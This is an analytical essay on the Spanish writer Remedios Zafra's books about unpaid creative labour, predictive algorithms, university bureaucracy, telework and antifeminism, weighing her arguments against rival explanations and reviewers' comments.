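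Zafra finds the hope that the journalist asked about in other people. While she was writing, she was losing her sight and hearing, and found she needed help. She began to think of fragility as a "communal seam", which joins people because they all have it. The pandemic then made everyone fragile at once. Her political model is online feminism, including #MeToo and the Latin American movement #NiUnaMenos, in which women spoke about violence that shame had kept private and discovered how many others had suffered it. She thinks workers could do the same with exhaustion and low pay. Near the end of the book, she tells her correspondent that hope should lie in "the process of collective imagination".

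Moreno praises the letters as an act of care towards readers and ends her review with that phrase. The letters move beyond the individual refusals of *El entusiasmo* and fit the problem better, since an unpaid offer fails only if most people turn it down. But recognising a shared problem is an early step. Workers then have to agree on a minimum fee or join a union, and deal with applicants who accept the work anyway. The journalist had asked for something concrete, and she could fairly have written again to ask about these steps.

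### Why the pay is low

In an aside, Badía Fumaz criticizes *El entusiasmo* for not pursuing the question of whether there are too many authors, now that digital tools have increased their number. If far more people want to write or exhibit than anyone will pay for, or if museums and universities have lost their funding, pay will be low however people feel about the work. Enthusiasm would then make low pay bearable rather than cause it.

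Zafra's own account contains much of this rival explanation. She writes about the surplus of trained women and about public authorities giving up their responsibilities. In the *Barcelona Metròpolis* article, she says that creators were once few compared with their potential audience, and that people now get hurt because they expect the visibility creators had then. She uses this to explain disappointment, but it would explain low fees just as well.

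The two explanations also overlap. Economists have long observed that people accept lower pay for work they like, and a strong vocation keeps people competing for jobs when they could earn more elsewhere, so enthusiasm helps to create the oversupply. It can also decide who gets the job, since employers with a hundred qualified applicants need some way to choose. But enthusiasm probably cannot keep pay low on its own, because an employer who had trouble filling a post would have to offer more money, however much the one applicant loved the work.

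García Vicente and Pérez Valera compare *El entusiasmo* with *Supersaurio* (2022), a novel by Meryem El Mehdati whose heroine has no creative vocation. She tries to do a doctorate and ends up as a trainee at a supermarket chain in Gran Canaria. She has no passion for supermarkets and copes with the job through sarcasm, but she accepts its terms, largely because she wants a better life for her parents. A novel is not evidence about wages, but her situation is plausible in Spain, where, as the *La Marea* interviewer reminded Zafra, youth unemployment stood at about 40 per cent. Zafra had expected *El entusiasmo* to reach a small creative readership, and was surprised when people from other fields wrote to her. She took this as a sign that the problem was wider than she had thought, and it also suggests that a love of art is not the main cause.

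Zafra argues that enthusiasm causes low pay, but she does not compare incomes. A survey showing that most artists earn very little would not settle the question, because oversupply and weak funding would also lead to low incomes. A better test would compare pay in fields that are equally crowded but differ in how much people love the work, or track fees at institutions whose budgets suddenly rise. If fees rise while applicants remain as keen as before, the budget was the main constraint. On the present evidence, enthusiasm explains why workers accept visibility instead of money and why they find it hard to complain together, but oversupply and weak funding better explain how little money there is.

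### Creative poverty before the internet

In his review, Martín names neoliberal policy and the internet as the two key factors in Zafra's account. The poverty of writers is much older than either, and unpaid internships and hourly contracts do not depend on the internet. Zafra quotes Adam Smith's remark that "scholar" and "beggar" were almost synonyms before the invention of printing. She also quotes a scene by the Swiss writer Robert Walser in which a poor poet receives a gift of money and a little speech about how grateful he should be. *URU* compares today's collaborators with the apprentices of earlier centuries, who were supposed to feel privileged to belong to a master's team.

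Zafra does not claim that the problem is new, but she says that these inheritances now operate in a world that the network has profoundly changed. Far more people can publish, so each has more competitors. They can also see one another's numbers and carry the means of working everywhere. Zafra told Ibánez (2022) that cultural and academic workers now promote themselves online for "payment with eyes", and that this exposure makes them more vulnerable because the work on display has their name on it.

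Platforms have also turned the old promise of money later into an explicit rule. Asencio Navarro gives the example of YouTube, which at the time of his 2021 article shared advertising income only with channels that had at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of public viewing in the previous twelve months. Creators who never reached that threshold received no share of the income, but the requirement was exact, whereas a museum that offers an artist "exposure" doesn't say when the money will come.

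## Algorithms, bureaucracy and artificial intelligence

YouTube's threshold rewards people who already have an audience. In *El bucle invisible* ("The Invisible Loop", 2022), Zafra traces similar rules, which base decisions on the past, from the platforms into public services and universities. *El informe* ("The Report", 2024) is about her own workplace and the forms that fill the working day there.

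### The loop

Zafra writes that the loop "silently and repeatedly" tends to presuppose that a poor man's son will stay poor and that a thief will steal again, a line *La Marea* quoted to her in January 2023. Tania Hernández González (2023) explains the reasoning in the book review *Remedios Zafra, El bucle invisible*. A predictive system relies on data about what most people have done. Its users then treat the resulting percentage as a fixed fact, although it came from particular social and economic conditions, and their decisions help keep those conditions in place. For example, if a bank turns down applicants from a poor district because earlier borrowers there defaulted, it will probably find the district just as poor when it next updates its data.

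Lists of the "most followed" and "most seen" repeat themselves in a similar way, as Zafra argued in *Ojos y capital*. She now adds that numbers show how much, what and who, but not why or how. A statistic that links a group to some behaviour describes the present and doesn't show that the behaviour has to continue.

Zafra argues that habits and rituals give people some stability in an unpredictable day, but that repetition becomes a problem when people can't see what they are repeating. Most programs run on closed code owned by companies, which design them to make money. Zafra adds that the programmers are mostly white, middle-class men, and that people lose track of time in front of a screen. She told *La Marea* that all human cultures rely on repetition to some extent, but that the technology industry now has enormous scale and economic power.

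In the interview, Zafra gives the example of picture-based and talk-based platforms. Young women are prominent on Instagram, while the most influential people on YouTube and Twitch are young men who started with video games and moved on to opinions. Zafra sees this as an old division that associates women with bodies and men with ideas. She gives no audience figures, and the pattern might be due as much to what users bring to the platforms as to how the platforms are designed.

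The theory fits some systems better than others. A recommendation service with a long record of one person's choices can treat that person quite differently from the majority, and may limit them to what they chose in the past rather than what everyone else chose. One of the book's most vivid examples may not involve prediction. When Zafra tried to contact certain health services, a robotic voice usually offered her a set of options, and the call ended if none of them matched her circumstances. A phone menu like this needs no data about the caller. People wrote the options and decided not to pay for someone to answer the calls. Zafra makes roughly this point when she says that organisations sometimes leave people out on purpose because serving them isn't profitable. She asks for money and staff, which would be a fairly simple remedy in such a case.

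Universities also put lecturers, researchers and students through one evaluation after another. Papers take a standard form, and research topics have to fit the institution's existing categories. Zafra calls the result a "frightened culture". When *La Marea* asked whether students suffer most, she answered that lecturers and researchers also lose a great deal, and that many overload themselves to put students first. She said her criticism came from a deep love of the public university.

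### Getting out of it

Zafra told the magazine that a person breaks a loop by confronting the inertia or swerving away from it. Exhaustion or awareness can prompt this, she said, but one person's swerve changes little unless it spreads. One example in the book is the Great Resignation, when many people quit their jobs during the pandemic. When the interviewer asked for others, Zafra gave feminism, as she had in *Frágiles*.

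The book ends with this idea of contagion. According to Hernández González, Zafra thinks that someone who stops to examine a habit opens up possibilities for the people nearby, but that collective change also needs calmer reflection, more commitment to research and education, and less economic power over citizens. This is a little circular, because the loop is supposed to prevent those conditions. Zafra could reply that feminists did not wait for favourable conditions either.

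A second difficulty concerns who owns the machines. Zafra said in the interview that technology "was never the problem", and blamed the power that controls it. She wants technology that people can alter, switch off and use for the social good. The data sheet from the book's publisher, Ediciones Nobel (2022), likewise presents cooperation and empathy through technology as possible. But if a prediction harms people because it treats past behaviour as a fixed fact, a public agency with open code and good intentions could do the same harm, since a change of owner would address the profit motive but not the statistical method.

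In *El malestar bueno*, a booklet based on a lecture for Cristianisme i Justícia, Zafra (2025) asks how anyone notices an invisible loop in the first place. The title means "the good discomfort", the kind that suddenly makes a familiar situation unbearable. She takes her example from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who describes a scene in Rossellini's film *Europa '51* in which the heroine passes the same factory as always but this time can't bear it.

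Zafra then retells a story from *#Despacio* in which a woman at the station sees a tiny creature in a puddle with its arms raised, as if asking for help, and finally lifts it out. In the creature's version, it lived in the puddle and was carrying its wishes in its arms until a giant made it drop them and left it on a platform where other giants walk without looking down. The story rather undercuts Zafra's statement in the same booklet that she writes to disturb her readers, since it shows that disturbing people for their own good can go badly wrong. She moves on without resolving the story.

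### A request for a computer

Anagrama's page for *El informe* (2024) recalls the old promise that machines would do the work while people enjoyed their leisure. Zafra begins the book with her own computer, which was very old and could no longer do the work. She asked her institution for a new one. According to Pepe Ferreira's *Reseña de Zafra (2024). El informe* (2025), the institution first wanted a project with an introduction, objectives, a justification, its merits and the advances she expected to make.

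After checking that she had understood correctly, Zafra wrote what she calls an "ineffable report", which became the book. She writes as if filling in the sections of the form, but tells the bureaucracy, in an intimate tone, about pain, guilt and what drew her to research. According to Castro Caballero (2025), in *The Work of Writing in the Age of Neoliberal Academia*, the chapters follow rules that limit each one to a single topic and eight pages. They open with unattributed quotations, so readers have to recognise Simone Weil, Albert Camus or Fernando Pessoa for themselves.

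The drawing on the cover is by the artist Marta Azparren, who filmed women working in a factory and used graphite-tipped gloves to copy their repeated movements onto a large sheet of paper. Zafra told *La Marea* in 2024 that people imagine intellectual work as the opposite of this, and that she wanted to show that it is becoming repetitive too.

Zafra blames much of the drift on software that institutions present as "self-management". It promises flexibility by letting workers do things for themselves, but in her account it leaves them with the tedious jobs and adds new ones, along with "diabolical forms" and applications designed to extract data and monitor workers. Universities, the humanities and culture suffer particularly, because people there must describe their work in terms that don't suit it. Researchers and teachers spend the day explaining what they work on, how and why, which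 leaves less time for the work itself.

This causes bureaucratic sadness. Someone may have the job they always wanted, even a permanent one, and slowly stop caring about it because they so rarely get to do it. In a passage that Pepe Ferreira quotes, Zafra says that applications, competitions and reports create an "appearance of meaning". The experts who judge them are also short of time and competing. She told *La Marea* that the long rivalry for a little stability makes workers vengeful, so they later impose the same demands on the colleagues they evaluate.

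The book describes a scientist who spends half the year on a research project in Bilbao and the other half herding goats in the south of France, because herding elsewhere in Europe can pay at least as much as a Spanish postdoctoral post. Her case illustrates devaluation, but its causes are low pay and temporary contracts, so shorter forms would not give her a salary for the other six months.

### Telework, refusal and doing less

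Zafra thinks working from home can be emancipating when it lets people concentrate on work that motivates them. In the 2024 interview, she objected that employers treat telework as something workers can lose if their results disappoint, so people overwork at home to keep it. Workers also choose where they work but have usually given up choosing when, since online "night never falls". Some get so tired that they ask for an office and a timetable again. Zafra wants limits and regulation.

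Zafra is also suspicious of holidays. People take a few weeks offline to "recharge their batteries", a phrase that implies they rest for the sake of work. In *El informe* she wants time that is neither work nor preparation for it.

Making such time begins with saying no. Zafra compares a refusal to taking a hose out of a bucket, which leaves the bucket empty. People who are "neither rich nor brave" need friends or colleagues to tell them to stop when they are about to accept by default, and people in privileged positions to change everyone's working conditions. Giving those with power a task is an advance on *Frágiles*. Their help matters more with paperwork than with unpaid favours, because a temporary lecturer who declines a compulsory evaluation may lose the job, whereas a writer can decline to contribute a free article.

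Zafra's larger aim is to do less and do it better, with more depth and social value. This is difficult because evaluators count publications, so a researcher who publishes one good book while rivals publish ten articles needs a committee that will read the book. In another passage from *El informe* that Pepe Ferreira quotes, Zafra lists measures already under discussion, including shorter working hours, redistribution of work and more jobs of social value. Governments and employers would have to carry out most of these, even if many individuals learned to say no.

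### The reviews

Castro Caballero, a doctoral candidate, finds *El informe* hard to read in places and some of its topics repetitive, particularly the digressions on writing and freedom. He excuses the repetition as a way of imitating the automated academic writing that Zafra complains about. Zafra may well have intended this, but the defence is generous because it could excuse almost any repetitive book about repetition. He still recommends the book to people on the verge of burnout and says the narrative overwhelmed him.

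Pepe Ferreira, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, is more positive about the book. She credits Zafra with naming something academics had been discussing in corridors and cafeterias, and places the book in a feminist tradition that treats emotion and bodily experience as sources of knowledge. Her reservations concern the issues underlying the argument. She thinks the book raises a problem about the quality of research, especially now that AI complicates it, and suggests that women, racialised people and LGBTQIA+ people may suffer more than others from the decline in academic work.

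Zafra claims that working conditions got worse wherever women arrived. Pepe Ferreira adds figures from a 2021 government report, in which women were about 41 per cent of Spain's researchers but only 24.1 per cent of full professors at its public universities. These figures show that women are underrepresented among full professors, but showing that conditions declined after women arrived, or because they did, would take a comparison over time. Pepe Ferreira also notes that almost all the readers' letters in the book come from women in academia, though women may be more likely than men to write to Zafra.

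### Does software remove tedious work or add to it?

The answer depends partly on whose time one counts. Suppose an online expenses form saves the accounts office an hour but takes forty researchers ten minutes each. The office records a gain, although the institution loses more than five hours overall. Boxes also tend to accumulate on the form, because the person who adds one doesn't have to fill it in. This is probably the best version of Zafra's claim, and it can hold even when the software works well.

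The computer request that Zafra starts from is a less clear example. Its absurd part was the rule that she submit a research project, and she would have had the same trouble with a paper form. Software can make such rules easier to impose, but somebody still has to want them. Pepe Ferreira traces part of that demand to the management reforms that brought market competition and numerical indicators into universities from the 1980s, before most of today's applications existed.

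She also cites surveys in which seven in ten workers in Spain had suffered burnout in 2023 and 96 per cent of employees reported symptoms, a share too high to distinguish much between employees. The causes she lists include extra responsibilities after colleagues left or lost their jobs, and lack of support from management, at 44 per cent each. These figures cover workers in general rather than researchers, and similar results could also occur in an understaffed office that had introduced no new software.

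A fair test of whether software adds work would compare the same jobs before and after a new system arrives. It would count the minutes saved, the time spent on new tasks such as checking and correcting, and any work that moves to somebody else. With AI, the test would also have to run long enough to include the institution's response. For example, a program that drafts a justification in a minute saves time only until the committee receives more and longer applications and asks for something extra. Zafra's testimony and her readers' letters show that software can add work, but not how often or how much.

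She also does not think this is inevitable, and she would gladly see forms automated. Near the end of *El informe*, in a passage that Castro Caballero quotes, she imagines escaping the "merely executive" tasks that a computer program could handle, to recover the concentration needed for thinking and writing.

### Artificial intelligence by name

The two books mostly concern algorithms and office software in general, but Zafra has discussed AI specifically in public talks and the 2025 booklet. Her best-known remark on AI comes from a debate at the Monastery of Pedralbes in Barcelona, which the newspaper *Ara* reported on 26 March 2025: "AI writes poems, and cultural workers write invoices, and this is terrible." She complained that cultural workers have less and less time to create, and that new technologies increase their bureaucratic tasks.

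The line is about how people have divided the work. AI doesn't require museums to leave invoices to poets, and a system that can write a poem can probably help with an invoice too. But the remark also contains a worry that better office software would not remove, which is that cultural workers freed from invoices might still have trouble selling their work if AI kept writing poems.

In *El malestar bueno*, published in September 2025, Zafra writes about truth. She says that AI can now alter how people perceive the past, which encourages scepticism and denialism, and she repeats the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's warning about persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale. People may believe a false picture or dismiss a true one because it could be false.

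The same booklet treats AI as a way of knowing people. Following the anthropologist Paula Sibilia, Zafra contrasts introspection with newer methods that rely on data, algorithms, AI and biometrics. Companies collect the traces people leave online and use them to predict and manage behaviour. She grants that, at best, users get some of this information back and learn something about themselves. But she thinks they wrongly assume that somebody impartial is looking after the rest, when the purpose is profit. She adds that political changes in the United States in 2025 openly joined "imperialist" technological power to business. She does not discuss AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend) or catastrophic risk in any of these statements.

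### Antifeminism and anti-intellectualism

Zafra brought technology, work and feminism together in a lecture on 19 March 2026. In the abstract on the Museo Reina Sofía page, she says it is no coincidence that antifeminism is growing as an anti-intellectual movement. She argues that people who want to defend inequality have to discredit gender studies and equality policies, and that to do so they also attack the universities, research centres and art institutions where those ideas developed. She thinks these attacks weaken feminism in turn, because feminist demands have been strongest when education played a leading part in society.

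Zafra argues that hoaxes on social networks damage trust in science and that scopic value works against careful thought. She also argues that techno-libertarians use the resentment of many men to protect old privileges in the digital world.

The abstract gives a plausible motive for attacking both feminism and universities, but no evidence of how often people attack both. Someone can distrust professors because of tuition fees or public-health rules without caring much about gender, and some critics of feminism are professors. Surveys that asked the same people about both subjects over several years would help show whether one attitude reinforces the other, as Zafra says, or whether both come from a wider political loyalty.

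She also extends her earlier parallel between patriarchy and overwork to the control of work through technology, adding that both isolate people at home.

Zafra had already qualified this parallel in *El malestar bueno*. The overworked professional hopes for success that others will see, whereas the traditional housewife's reward was partly that nobody talked about her, and she faced direct coercion if she stopped doing the housework. This difference affects the remedy. Women who described their lives in public broke a silence that had kept them apart, but cultural workers already do this all day, so one more post about exhaustion can easily become more unpaid content.
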